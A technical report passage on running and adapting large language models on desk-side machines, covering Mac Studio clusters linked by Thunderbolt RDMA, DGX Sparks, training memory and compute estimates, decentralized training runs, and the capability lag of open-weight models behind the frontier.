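Apple's version of RDMA is more limited than the name implies. Apple's *TN3205*, a technical note for developers, explains that it supports only sending and receiving. The receiving Mac must first set aside a buffer, and the Thunderbolt hardware then copies the incoming data there. Each Mac keeps its share of the model's parameters in its own memory and sends the others only small intermediate results, although Apple advertises a "vast shared memory pool". If a Mac instead fetched parameters from another over a 10 GB/s cable,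 even half of the 18.5 GB that DeepSeek-V3 uses for each token would take almost a second.

### Mesh and ring wiring

A Thunderbolt cable connects exactly two machines. In a mesh, every Mac has a cable to every other Mac, so three Macs need three cables and four need six. In a ring, each Mac connects only to its two neighbors. Data for a more distant Mac has to pass through the ones in between, and Apple notes that the program has to forward it because the Thunderbolt link can't route data.

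A mesh is faster for small messages, while a ring can be faster for large ones. Suppose four Macs each have a partial result and all need the sum. In a mesh, each Mac can send its numbers straight to the other three in one step. In the standard ring method, the Macs cut the numbers into quarters and pass the quarters around, adding as they go, which takes six steps. But a ring leaves ports free, so the owner can run up to three cables to each neighbor, depending on the Mac.

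The table assumes a latency of 10 microseconds per step, a bandwidth of 10 GB per second per cable, and DeepSeek-V3's 14 kilobytes per token.

| Data from each Mac | Mesh, one cable per pair | Ring, three cables per neighbor |
|---|---|---|
| One token, 14 KB | 11 microseconds | 61 microseconds |
| A prompt of 8,000 tokens, about 115 MB | 11.5 milliseconds | 5.8 milliseconds |

Generating an answer involves many small messages, so a mesh suits it better than a ring, which is better for processing long prompts (prefill) and for the large updates in training. On Macs wired as a mesh, JACCL selects either method based on the operation and message size.

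### Geerling's test of four Macs

In December 2025, Apple lent four M3 Ultra Mac Studios to Geerling, a YouTuber who builds small clusters. Two had 512 GB of memory and cost $11,699 each, and two had 256 GB and cost $8,099 each. Together they had 1.5 terabytes of memory and cost just under $40,000, including large drives. He tested them with prerelease software, which had many bugs at first.

He ran three large mixture-of-experts models with two programs. Exo used RDMA, and llama.cpp didn't. AppleInsider gives the results from his charts, in tokens per second:

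| Model | Program | One Mac | Two Macs | Four Macs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | llama.cpp, no RDMA | 20.4 | 17.2 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | Exo, RDMA | 19.5 | 26.2 | 31.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, 671B | Exo, RDMA | 21.1 | 27.8 | 32.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, 1T | llama.cpp, no RDMA | too large | 18.5 | – |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, 1T | Exo, RDMA | too large | 21.6 | 28.3 |

With llama.cpp, Qwen3 slowed down as Geerling added machines. A token took 49 milliseconds on one Mac, 58 on two and 66 on four. The program uses pipeline parallelism, in which the machines work on each token in turn, so adding machines doesn't shorten the calculation, and the handovers between them take extra time. Network latency adds less than a millisecond on four Macs, at 300 microseconds for each of three handovers. Most of the increase probably comes from the way llama.cpp sends instructions and results between machines,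 which Geerling calls inefficient. To his surprise, DeepSeek V3.1 ran slightly faster with llama.cpp on two Macs than on one.

Exo evidently split each layer across the machines, because otherwise adding machines wouldn't have sped up a single answer. The comparison with llama.cpp therefore reflects both a different way of dividing the model and a faster connection.

*Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* (Weinbach, 2025) shows more clearly what RDMA contributes. On the same configuration, also lent by Apple, Kimi K2 ran at about 25 tokens per second with RDMA and 5 over a standard connection. The latter is much lower than the 18.5 Geerling got from llama.cpp without RDMA, probably because Weinbach's software split every layer and had to exchange data over the slow connection more than a hundred times per token. Without RDMA, an owner is probably better off giving each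 machine whole layers.

Even with RDMA, each extra machine helps less than the one before. Going from one Mac to four made Qwen3 run 1.6 times as fast and DeepSeek V3.1 run 1.5 times as fast. Noqta quotes a speedup of 3.2 for Exo on four devices, but its example goes from about 19 to 32 tokens per second, which is a speedup of about 1.7.

In Geerling's tests, Qwen3 took 51 milliseconds per token on one Mac, 38 on two and 31 on four. That is almost exactly what would happen if 25 milliseconds of the work stayed the same and the other 26 were shared equally among the machines. The split for DeepSeek V3.1 is nearly the same, with 25 milliseconds fixed and 23 shared. The fixed part presumably includes communication and the delay of starting many small calculations, though these can't be separated with only three measurements. If the pattern continued, eight Macs would run Qwen3 at about 35 tokens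 per second, and adding more would never raise the speed above 40.

The clusters use little electricity. Weinbach measured a peak of under 450 watts for all four Macs. heise's *AI Cluster* reports about 500 watts for Apple's demonstration of Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, which ran on four 512 GB machines that would have cost almost 47,000 euros. One M3 Ultra running a model alone can draw about 200 watts, according to Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026). Each Mac in the clusters therefore drew little more than half as much, which fits with the machines spending much of their time waiting for one another.

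Neither tester thought the cluster was worth its price for one person. Weinbach points out that buying tokens from a cloud service is cheaper, and guesses that a server with Nvidia's B200 chips would have at least 50 times the throughput. He sees more sense in linking Macs an office already owns. Such a cluster would appear in sales records only as a few ordinary workstations, perhaps bought years apart for video editing.

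### Apple's figures from 2026

Dense models gain more from a cluster. At its 2026 developer conference, Apple showed four M3 Ultras running Qwen 3.6, a dense model with 27 billion parameters, at nearly three times the speed of one. Although the model is small, it uses all of its parameters for every token. At 16 bits per parameter, which the demonstration appears to use, the machines must read 54 GB per token, almost three times as much as for DeepSeek-V3 at 4 bits. The fixed delays matter less when there is more reading to divide among the machines.

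Apple claims that four M5 Ultra Mac Studios run models up to three times as fast as one. In October 2026, four of these machines generated 36.73 tokens per second with a context of about 8,000 tokens while running Muse Spark Open, Meta's model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, according to the Korean site KMUG in *맥 스튜디오 4대로 8,160억 매개변수 AI 모델 구동…초당 36토큰 넘어* (2026). Going from two machines to four also shortened the wait for the first token considerably. Voorhees (2026) reports in *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an Over 800 Billion Parameter Model* that Meta worked closely with Apple to get the model running on these machines.

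That is fast enough for one reader but far below the hardware's theoretical limit. At 4.8 bits per parameter, the active parameters take up about 25 GB, so the combined memory bandwidth of four M5 Ultras would allow roughly 190 tokens per second. The cluster reached a fifth of that. It was slower than even the limit for a single M5 Ultra, which would be 48 tokens per second if one machine had enough memory for the model.

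Geerling's and Apple's measurements show that tensor parallelism works over these links for a single user. Before such results, it was reasonable to doubt this. The programmer antirez bet that it wasn't viable between two Macs or two DGX Sparks, and pointed to the speed of NVLink. The gap between the measured results and the ceiling suggests that antirez was right to worry about efficiency.

The M5 Ultra cluster results come from Apple, and outside testers have had little chance to check them. *Muse Spark Open* (Fernandez, 2026) noted on October 21 that the 512 GB machines hadn't been delivered and that no independent review had confirmed the cost of running the model. In November, Tom's Hardware reported a wait of 13 to 15 weeks for a new Mac Studio.

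Late-2026 prices favor buying more machines with less memory each. For Muse Spark Open, four 256 GB Macs cost about $43,200 in total, while two 512 GB Macs cost about $44,600. The four also have twice the combined memory bandwidth and computing power.

Clusters can also hold models with well over a trillion parameters. The software company MindStudio describes Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, running on four 512 GB Mac Studios linked as a mesh. This version takes up 817 GB, or about 2.3 bits per parameter, so its answers are probably worse than the full model's.

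### Linked DGX Sparks and mixed clusters

Two DGX Sparks can share a model through their 200 Gb/s network ports. Geerling compared one M3 Ultra with a pair of Dell computers built around the Spark's chip. The Mac was faster and more efficient, and it had twice the pair's combined memory. The specifications are consistent with this result for text generation, since the M3 Ultra has 819 GB per second of memory bandwidth and two Sparks have a combined 546.

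Nvidia rates two linked Sparks for models of up to 405 billion parameters, but that rating reflects their memory capacity more than their speed. If every parameter is active, as in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the pair has to read about 203 GB from memory for each token at 4 bits per parameter. That limits it to at most 2.7 tokens per second, about half the speed at which people read. A mixture-of-experts model of the same size would run much faster.

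Exo Labs has also combined a Spark with a Mac, using each for the work it does better. Willison describes an experiment in which a Spark handled prefill and an M3 Ultra handled decode. By Exo's figures, the Spark had about four times the Mac's computing power (100 trillion operations per second against 26), while the Mac had three times the memory bandwidth. The Spark sent its KV cache to the Mac over 10 Gb/s Ethernet, sending the earlier layers while it was still computing the later ones.

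The Ethernet link is fast enough to carry most of the cache while the Spark is still processing the prompt. With Llama 3.1 70B, an 8,000-token prompt produces about 2.6 GB of cache, which takes around 2 seconds to send. The Spark needs about 10 seconds to process that prompt.

Newer Macs have little need for this arrangement. If the M5 Ultra really has up to 4.3 times the computing power of the M3 Ultra, it reaches about 112 trillion operations per second by the same count and doesn't need a Spark for prefill.

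Splitting one model between NVIDIA and Apple machines is harder. In *Distributed LLM Inference Across NVIDIA Blackwell and Apple Silicon Over 10GbE*, Jaiswal connected a Spark to an older M2 Ultra Mac Studio for a total of 248 GB of memory. An article about the same pair of machines, *Distributed LLM Inference on NVIDIA Blackwell and Apple Silicon via 10GbE*, reports that Exo failed and that llama.cpp's slower method worked.

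Hellas' *Bonus Round I* describes Linux software that can communicate with Apple's RDMA. In May 2026 its developer linked a MacBook Pro to a home-built router with an AMD processor. Small messages made the round trip in about 10 microseconds, which supports the low latencies assumed for Thunderbolt. But a model with half a billion parameters ran at only about 9 tokens per second, when the MacBook alone should generate hundreds, and the computers often froze. Two Strix Halo mini-PCs linked through the developer's own software performed better, with a bandwidth of roughly 48 Gb/s and a latency of roughly 7 microseconds.

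Mixing generations of Mac should be much easier. An Apple engineer said in the forum thread *Different architecture M-chip connected over RDMA for inference* that an M5 Pro laptop and an M3 Ultra desktop should work together.

### Why Mac clusters stop at about four

By the end of 2025, Geerling had seen RDMA clusters of no more than four Macs. As far as he could tell, nobody made a Thunderbolt 5 switch, which would connect many machines through one box. Without a switch, the Macs have to be cabled directly to each other in a mesh, and each cable takes up a port on both machines. The new Mac Studio has four Thunderbolt 5 ports at the back and, on some models, two more at the front.

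Six ports on each Mac would allow a mesh of seven Macs with 21 cables. But tensor parallelism has to divide each layer evenly, and MindStudio says this limits clusters to powers of two. The next size after four would be eight, and a mesh of eight would need seven ports on every Mac, one more than any Mac Studio has.

A ring can include more machines because each needs only two ports. Apple shows one with five Macs. But the longer path increases latency, and tensor parallelism needs low latency to speed up an answer. A larger ring is more useful for holding a bigger model, or for serving several people whose requests can follow one another through the machines.

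Apple's choice of connector limits the size of Mac clusters. The DGX Spark's network port works with ordinary data-center switches, and Geerling suggested that Apple could replace a Thunderbolt port or two with the same kind of port. If Apple did so, regulators could no longer rely on Mac clusters staying small.

### Crashes and remote management

Geerling found that the cluster performed very well when it worked, but models sometimes failed to load, and he was glad to have a script that could restart all four Macs at once. In a standard supercomputer benchmark, four Macs linked by slow Ethernet reached 3.7 trillion 64-bit operations per second, compared with 1.3 trillion for one. When linked by Thunderbolt without RDMA, the Macs crashed after about a minute.

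Managing the Macs remotely was awkward too. Geerling couldn't install a macOS upgrade from the command line and had to use screen sharing to click through it on each Mac. At first, owners also had to restart each Mac in recovery mode and type a command to turn on RDMA, but Apple has since added a switch in Settings. Apple advises owners to turn off automatic sleep because they can't wake a sleeping Mac over Thunderbolt. Geerling also doubted that the Thunderbolt plugs, which don't lock, would hold up for long in many workplaces.

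Linking even four machines can take a lot of work. *Project Report*, from UMFT, a medical university in Timișoara, Romania, describes a cluster of four Mac Studios running Exo. With only Thunderbolt cables between them, the Macs often failed to detect each other, and which ones connected depended on which link came up first.

The team then tried macOS's Thunderbolt Bridge, which joins all the ports into one network. Connections improved, but some runs still failed under load. RDMA needs details of the individual links, and the team suspected that the bridge hid them. Another possible cause is loops in the cabling, which occur in any mesh. In its technical note, Apple warns owners to turn the bridge off when cables form loops, because data can then circulate endlessly and slow the network.

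Adding an ordinary Ethernet switch solved the problem. The Macs used Ethernet to find each other and coordinate, and kept Thunderbolt for the model's data. In Apple's own demonstration, a laptop similarly starts the programs over the local network before the Macs begin to communicate over Thunderbolt.

The university's cluster then ran three models reliably when each Mac held a group of layers. When Exo split every layer across the Macs, the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was stable, but the two GPT-OSS models failed on some runs. All three models would have fit on a single Mac Studio, so none of them needed a cluster. The team chose to give each Mac a group of layers, which was stable but doesn't produce a single answer faster.

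## What desk-side machines can and cannot train

The Mac clusters ran models that other companies had already trained. Training a model takes far more memory per parameter than running it and, for a large model, vastly more arithmetic. A desk-side machine can adapt a large trained model in hours, but would take tens of thousands of years to train a leading model from scratch.

### Why training takes more memory

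Training begins with a forward pass, in which the model predicts each token of a text. This costs two operations per parameter per token, the same as prefill. The software then measures how wrong the predictions were and works backward through the layers to find each parameter's gradient, a number for how changing that parameter would change the error. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, which gives the usual estimate for a whole training run:

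FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The machine also has to remember much more. An optimizer is the method that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. With Adam, a very common one, a typical setup needs 16 bytes per parameter:

- 2 bytes for the parameter at 16 bits
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more exact 32-bit copy of the parameter, because many changes are too small to register at 16 bits
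- 8 bytes for the optimizer state, which consists of running averages of the gradient and of its square

Running the same model at 4 bits takes half a byte per parameter. Training also needs room for activations, the intermediate results of each layer, because the backward pass uses them again. Their size depends on how much text the machine processes at once. Software can discard most of them and recompute them later, which takes up to a third more arithmetic.

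LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids most of this by freezing the original parameters and training a small set of new ones. A layer multiplies its input by large tables of parameters. A table W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million numbers. LoRA replaces W with W + B × A, where B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together, B and A hold 131,072 numbers, 1/128 as many as W.

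Only the add-on needs gradients and optimizer state. It takes 16 bytes for each of its own parameters, which works out to an eighth of a byte per parameter of the original model. The frozen parameters take another 2 bytes each at 16 bits, or half a byte each at 4 bits, in the variant known as QLoRA. Both variants also save about a third of the arithmetic, because the software doesn't compute gradients for the frozen parameters.

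The table gives the memory needed before activations.

| Model size | Full training | LoRA, 16-bit model | LoRA, 4-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 48 GB | 6 GB | 2 GB |
| 8 billion | 128 GB | 17 GB | 5 GB |
| 70 billion | 1,120 GB | 149 GB | 44 GB |
| 671 billion | 10,700 GB | 1,430 GB | 420 GB |

A DGX Spark has enough memory to train every weight of a 3-billion-parameter model, but not of an 8-billion-parameter one. It can adapt a 70-billion-parameter model with plenty of memory to spare. On paper, a 512 GB Mac Studio could adapt a model the size of DeepSeek-V3.

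Software can get around these limits. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) describes software that can train a 7-billion-parameter model on one gaming card with 16 GB of memory, although the model would need 112 GB at 16 bytes per parameter. The software uses 8-bit arithmetic, recomputes activations and moves data out of the card's memory until the card needs it. With four RTX 4090s, it can train a 32-billion-parameter model. These transfers are practical in training because, as in prefill, the card processes thousands of tokens each time it loads a layer.

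### Fine-tuning on a DGX Spark and on Macs

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, with or without LoRA. NVIDIA lists these peak speeds for one DGX Spark:

| Model | Method | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | full fine-tuning | 13,520 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LoRA | 6,970 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | LoRA, 4-bit model | 760 |

The text above NVIDIA's table gives speeds six to eight times those in the table, which the chip can't reach. Even the table's figures look too high. At six operations per parameter, the first job would need about 260 trillion operations per second, while the Spark's 16-bit peak should be around 125 trillion, a quarter of its 4-bit rate. NVIDIA probably multiplied the number of examples by the maximum length of 2,048 tokens, which counts short examples as if they were full length. The real speeds are probably well under half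 of those in the table.

NVIDIA also states that none of the three jobs can run on a 32 GB consumer card. That may be true of the exact settings it used, but *LLMQ* shows that suitable software can fit full training of a 7-billion-parameter model into 16 GB.

Apple demonstrated LoRA on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5. One M3 Ultra processed around 180 tokens per second, and four processed around 600. The four Macs used data parallelism, which needs little bandwidth with LoRA because the machines exchange gradients only for the add-on. If the add-on were 1/128 the model's size, each exchange would be about 140 MB, instead of 18 GB for the full model.

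At four operations per parameter for each token, processing 180 tokens per second takes about 6.5 trillion operations per second, a quarter of Exo's figure for the M3 Ultra. The demonstration used batches of just four examples per Mac, which probably left much of the chip idle. Even so, one Mac could train on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each in 15 hours, and four Macs could do it in less than 5.

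### From hours to machine-years

A single desk-side machine is too slow to train a large model from scratch. At a sustained 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10¹² seconds, or about 32,000 years.

Most desk-side machines would take even longer, because no chip runs at its peak throughout training. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* assumes 30 percent of peak for a very large cluster. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) measured 36 to 39 percent in the parts of their system that ran entirely on their own cards, which were rated at 504 trillion operations per second, the same as an RTX PRO 6000. At 35 percent, an RTX PRO 6000 would sustain 176 trillion operations per second, a DGX Spark 44 trillion and an M5 Ultra 39 trillion. The M5 Ultra's figure is the least certain because it is based on Apple's claimed speedup over the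 M3 Ultra.

| Job | FLOP | DGX Spark | M5 Ultra | RTX PRO 6000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt a 70-billion model with LoRA, 10 million tokens | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ | 18 hours | 20 hours | 4 hours |
| Train an 8.6-billion model on 500 billion tokens | 3.1 × 10²² | 22 years | 25 years | 5.5 years |
| Train DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2,400 years | 2,700 years | 590 years |
| A run of 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ | 72,000 years | 81,000 years | 18,000 years |

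If no machine ever had to wait for another, finishing the last job in 100 days would take about 260,000 Sparks or 66,000 RTX PRO 6000s. The Sparks would cost $1.8 billion. By Epoch AI's figures, training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about five times as much computation as that job. It was the largest training run at the time, and later ones have probably been larger.

Gaming cards can train very small models. *Puro-2B* describes a 2-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on RTX 5090s. According to the model card, *Puro 2B Base*, the final run took 22,514 card-hours, or 2.6 years for a single card, and cost $6,891 at rental prices. A version that cost about $4,400 had a higher average score on 15 tests than Qwen2-1.5B, which is similarly small.

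### Reinforcement learning with 14 Macs

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Miahi's *RL Post-Training on Macs* reports that generating the attempts often takes more than 90 percent of the time. This step is inference, so it suits desk-side machines.

In a run published in July 2026, Miahi trained LFM2.5-8B-A1B, a model with 8.3 billion parameters, to answer biomedical questions by searching research papers. Fourteen Macs in four countries generated the model's attempts, and one B200 data-center chip updated the model. Its success rate on new questions rose from 29 to 63 percent. Some of that gain probably came from searching more often, since the model searched on 22 percent of new questions early in the run and 83 percent at the end.

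The Macs used ordinary internet connections. The full model is 9 GB at 8 bits per parameter, and the B200 produced a new version about every ten minutes. Most changes were too small to alter a parameter's rounded 8-bit value, so the system sent only the values that had changed, typically 82 MB. The Macs kept working with slightly outdated versions instead of waiting, and the trainer rejected any attempt more than three versions old.

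About 14 Macs were enough to keep the B200 busy. A Mac could in principle do the B200's share of the work too. Full training of this model needs about 133 GB before activations, which fits in a 256 GB Mac Studio. Based on peak speeds, an M5 Ultra would be perhaps 20 times slower than the B200, so the run would take about two weeks instead of 17 hours.

A larger example is INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model from the company Prime Intellect. More than 800 nodes (separately connected machines) contributed attempts, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

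### Training methods that exchange updates rarely

Averaging updates after every step over a 1 Gb/s home connection would take 80 years for a model like DeepSeek-V3. With a more typical upload speed of 60 Mb/s and 32-bit updates, Epoch AI puts it at 5,000 years. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, cuts this by having the nodes communicate much less often:

1. Every node starts with the same copy of the model.
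2. Each trains its copy alone, on its own text, for up to 500 steps.
3. Each calculates how far its parameters have moved from the starting point.
4. The nodes average these differences, apply the result to the shared model and start again.

With 500 steps between exchanges, the 80 years shrink to about two months. The copies drift apart between exchanges, so the averaged model learns a little less from the same computation. Epoch AI reports that going from one node to eight hurts the model as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued, 10,000 nodes would need six times as much computation as a single cluster. But *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites evidence that the method works better as models grow and, in some settings, beats ordinary training.

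Nodes can also compress what they send. In training Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, the nodes divided each update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 most important from each block. Each of those took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block shrank from 131,072 bits to 896. The nodes saved the rest and added it to later updates. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the nodes trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds communicating, with uploads limited to 110 Mb/s. *DiLoCoX* (2025) reports pretraining a model with 107 billion parameters over a 1 Gb/s network.

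DiLoCo solves the bandwidth problem but not the memory problem, because every node needs a full copy of the model and its optimizer state. At 16 bytes per parameter, Covenant-72B needs about 1,150 GB per node, more than twice the memory of the largest Mac Studio. Each participant in its training run was expected to have at least eight B200s.

Other methods give each node only part of the model. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) places different experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different nodes. Agora, a system from the company Pluralis, uses pipeline parallelism with seven stages. For a text of 4,096 tokens, the results passed between stages would normally take up 84 MB and need more than three seconds to send over a 200 Mb/s connection. Pluralis designed its model so that these results can be compressed a hundredfold without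 loss. Nodes that hold the same stage average a random 5 percent of their parameters every 20 steps while training continues.

### Which chips the decentralized runs used

The table lists public runs in which separate participants trained a model from scratch over the internet. Most of the FLOP figures are based on six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Chips |
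|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | up to 112 H100s |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | – |
| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 37 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ | over 1,700 consumer cards |
| Covenant-72B | 2025–26 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | up to 20 groups of at least 8 B200s |
| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | mostly gaming and workstation cards |
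| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ | mixed |

Covenant-72B, the largest of these, ran on data-center chips. On standard tests it roughly matches Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, and Import AI's *ImportAI 449* likewise compares it to models from 2023 or 2024. The largest run that relied mainly on consumer and workstation cards, Pluralis-8B, used about a fifteenth as much computation. (Size guarantees little here: Lidin and colleagues measured 24 percent for Consilience 40B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25.)

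Even Pluralis-8B, described as a run on "predominantly consumer GPUs," depended less on home computers than that phrase suggests. RTX 4090s and 5090s made up 55 percent of the 330 contributed nodes, L40S server cards made up 22 percent, and the rest were workstation cards. The median contributor had 504 GB of main memory, which suggests servers more than gaming PCs. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* explains that its runs combine home cards with cloud servers and machines from rental marketplaces.

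Pluralis also ran the first and last stages entirely on 24 of its own cards, which provided 30 percent of the total computing power. It had another 20 cards in the middle stages. If those were the same type, the company supplied more than half of the total.

The system worked well. Avraham and colleagues report that it kept running for 40 days while contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times. It processed 63 percent as many tokens per unit of rated computing power as a cluster of H100s. Its final training error was close to that of a conventional cluster training the same design, although the cluster's run covered less than half as many steps.

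### Building a frontier model and adapting one

The number of machines is now a bigger obstacle to building a frontier model than the links between them. Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the computation used to train Grok 4. In December 2025, Epoch AI found a similar gap and estimated that decentralized runs were growing 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. If both trends held, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks the largest runs are technically feasible over the internet but doubts that volunteers or small companies will gather enough chips this decade.

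Folding@home, which simulates proteins, is the largest volunteer computing project so far and peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At full efficiency, that would deliver 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, about as much as GPT-4 took. At 24 percent of rated speed, which the Pluralis run achieved, it would deliver 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 took. The Pluralis run was far smaller. It admitted about 60 contributors at a time over 40 days, and requests to join came from only 612 internet addresses.

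A regulator worried about frontier training therefore has little reason to track individual Macs or Sparks, at least for now. Scattered data-center chips are a more immediate concern. Covenant-72B's participants each needed only a server's worth of B200s, and no single site had to look like a large data center. Google researchers are still developing the underlying method, most recently in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026).

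Adapting an open-weight model takes far less computation than training one from scratch because it builds on the training its developer has already done. The LoRA job in the table takes less than a thirty-millionth of the computation of a 10²⁶ run and finishes overnight on one workstation card. LoRA usually changes a model's behavior more than it adds to its knowledge, so the result depends heavily on the original model. A hardware rule meant to prevent such changes would still have to cover every machine that can do the job, down to gaming cards with 16 GB of memory.

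## How far models on desk-side machines trail the frontier

The usefulness of a desk-side machine depends largely on which open-weight models it can hold, whether its owner adapts models or only runs them. The most capable models at any time, called the frontier, are almost always closed, meaning that the developer keeps the parameters and sells access over the internet. Researchers usually express the gap as the number of months since frontier models were as capable as open-weight models are now. Their estimates range from three months to about a year.

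### The lag on one gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how far models small enough to run on one top gaming card trail the frontier. A model counted if its parameters, at a little over 4 bits each, fit in the card's memory alongside about 7 GB of KV cache and 2 GB of overhead. That allowed up to 28 billion parameters on an RTX 4090 and 40 billion on an RTX 5090. Epoch AI fitted one trend line to the best of these models and another to the best models of any kind, and averaged the time between the lines.

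| Measure | What it is | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | a combination of several benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | very hard science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | votes by people who compare two models' answers | 12.4 months |

EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Korean company LG, scored 74 percent on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 percent seven months earlier.

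The first three figures agree partly because the Artificial Analysis index includes both sets of questions. Epoch AI also warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Microsoft's Phi-4 is a likely example in Epoch AI's data. It beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on GPQA-Diamond by 57.5 percent to 49, but its LM Arena rating was 85 points lower, so voters would prefer its answer in only about 38 percent of direct comparisons. The 12-month figure may therefore be closer to what users experience, although votes on chat answers are a poor guide to performance on long coding tasks.

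### The lag for open-weight models of any size

A later study by Epoch AI did not limit model size and found that open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and found the last date on which the frontier was not significantly better than that model. The lag was the time between the two dates.

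The result depends on the meaning of "significantly". Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It used a lenient test, treating an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have a higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months.

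Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released on April 20, 2026, illustrates the stricter version. It scored 151.6, above OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which Google had released on November 18, 2025. The lag on April 20 was therefore five months, and it kept growing until a better open-weight model came out.

In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the average lag since January 2023 at about three months. The increase to four months may not mean much, because the earlier estimate had a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 5.3 months and the two studies averaged the lag differently. The lag also varied a lot within the earlier period. For a while in 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model.

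Epoch AI points out two weaknesses in its 2026 estimate, and both would make the true lag longer than estimated. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see in advance, and the leading companies don't always release their best models.

### What private and specialized tests found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, included private tests and got a longer lag. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. It used a method from school testing, which treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions:

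probability of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − capability))

The method finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the results. CAISI then converted each model's capability into a rating. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800, and GPT-5.5, the best closed model, got 1,260. GPT-5.5 therefore had about 14 times the odds of success on any task.

The benchmarks DeepSeek chose had suggested a lag of only about two months. CAISI also found a small gap on public tests such as GPQA-Diamond, where DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91. The gap was wider on PortBench, a private programming test, where V4 Pro scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them afterward to make DeepSeek look bad.

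The next leading open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, did better. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier.

In cybersecurity, the lag seems to have shrunk. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts the lag on hacking tasks at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The shorter figure comes from 70 separate tasks and the longer one from simulated attacks on whole networks, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

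*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) also finds that open-weight models are catching up faster. It divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each. They took 8.5 months in the era of reasoning models, which began in September 2024, and 4.8 to 6 months in the current era of agents. But closed models have pulled ahead again at the start of each new era, so a short lag late in an era may not last. Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the paper's tests, yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues still prefer Fable for their daily work.

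### Which models fit on which machines

A 512 GB Mac Studio has 16 times the memory of an RTX 5090, so the lag for models it can run should be between the lag for models that fit on gaming cards and the lag for open-weight models of any size. *111 posts tagged “ai-in-china”* (Willison, 2026) gives the sizes of most leading open-weight models. The table uses the published file size for models released in about 4 bits and assumes 4.8 bits per parameter for the rest.

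| Model | Parameters | Memory for parameters | Smallest suitable setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion | 16 GB | one RTX 4090 or 5090 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash-Next | 125 billion | 73 to 109 GB in compressed versions | one DGX Spark |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 304 billion | 167 GB | one 256 GB Mac Studio |
| GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 452 GB | one 512 GB Mac Studio |
| Hy4 Preview | 770 billion | 462 GB | one 512 GB Mac Studio |
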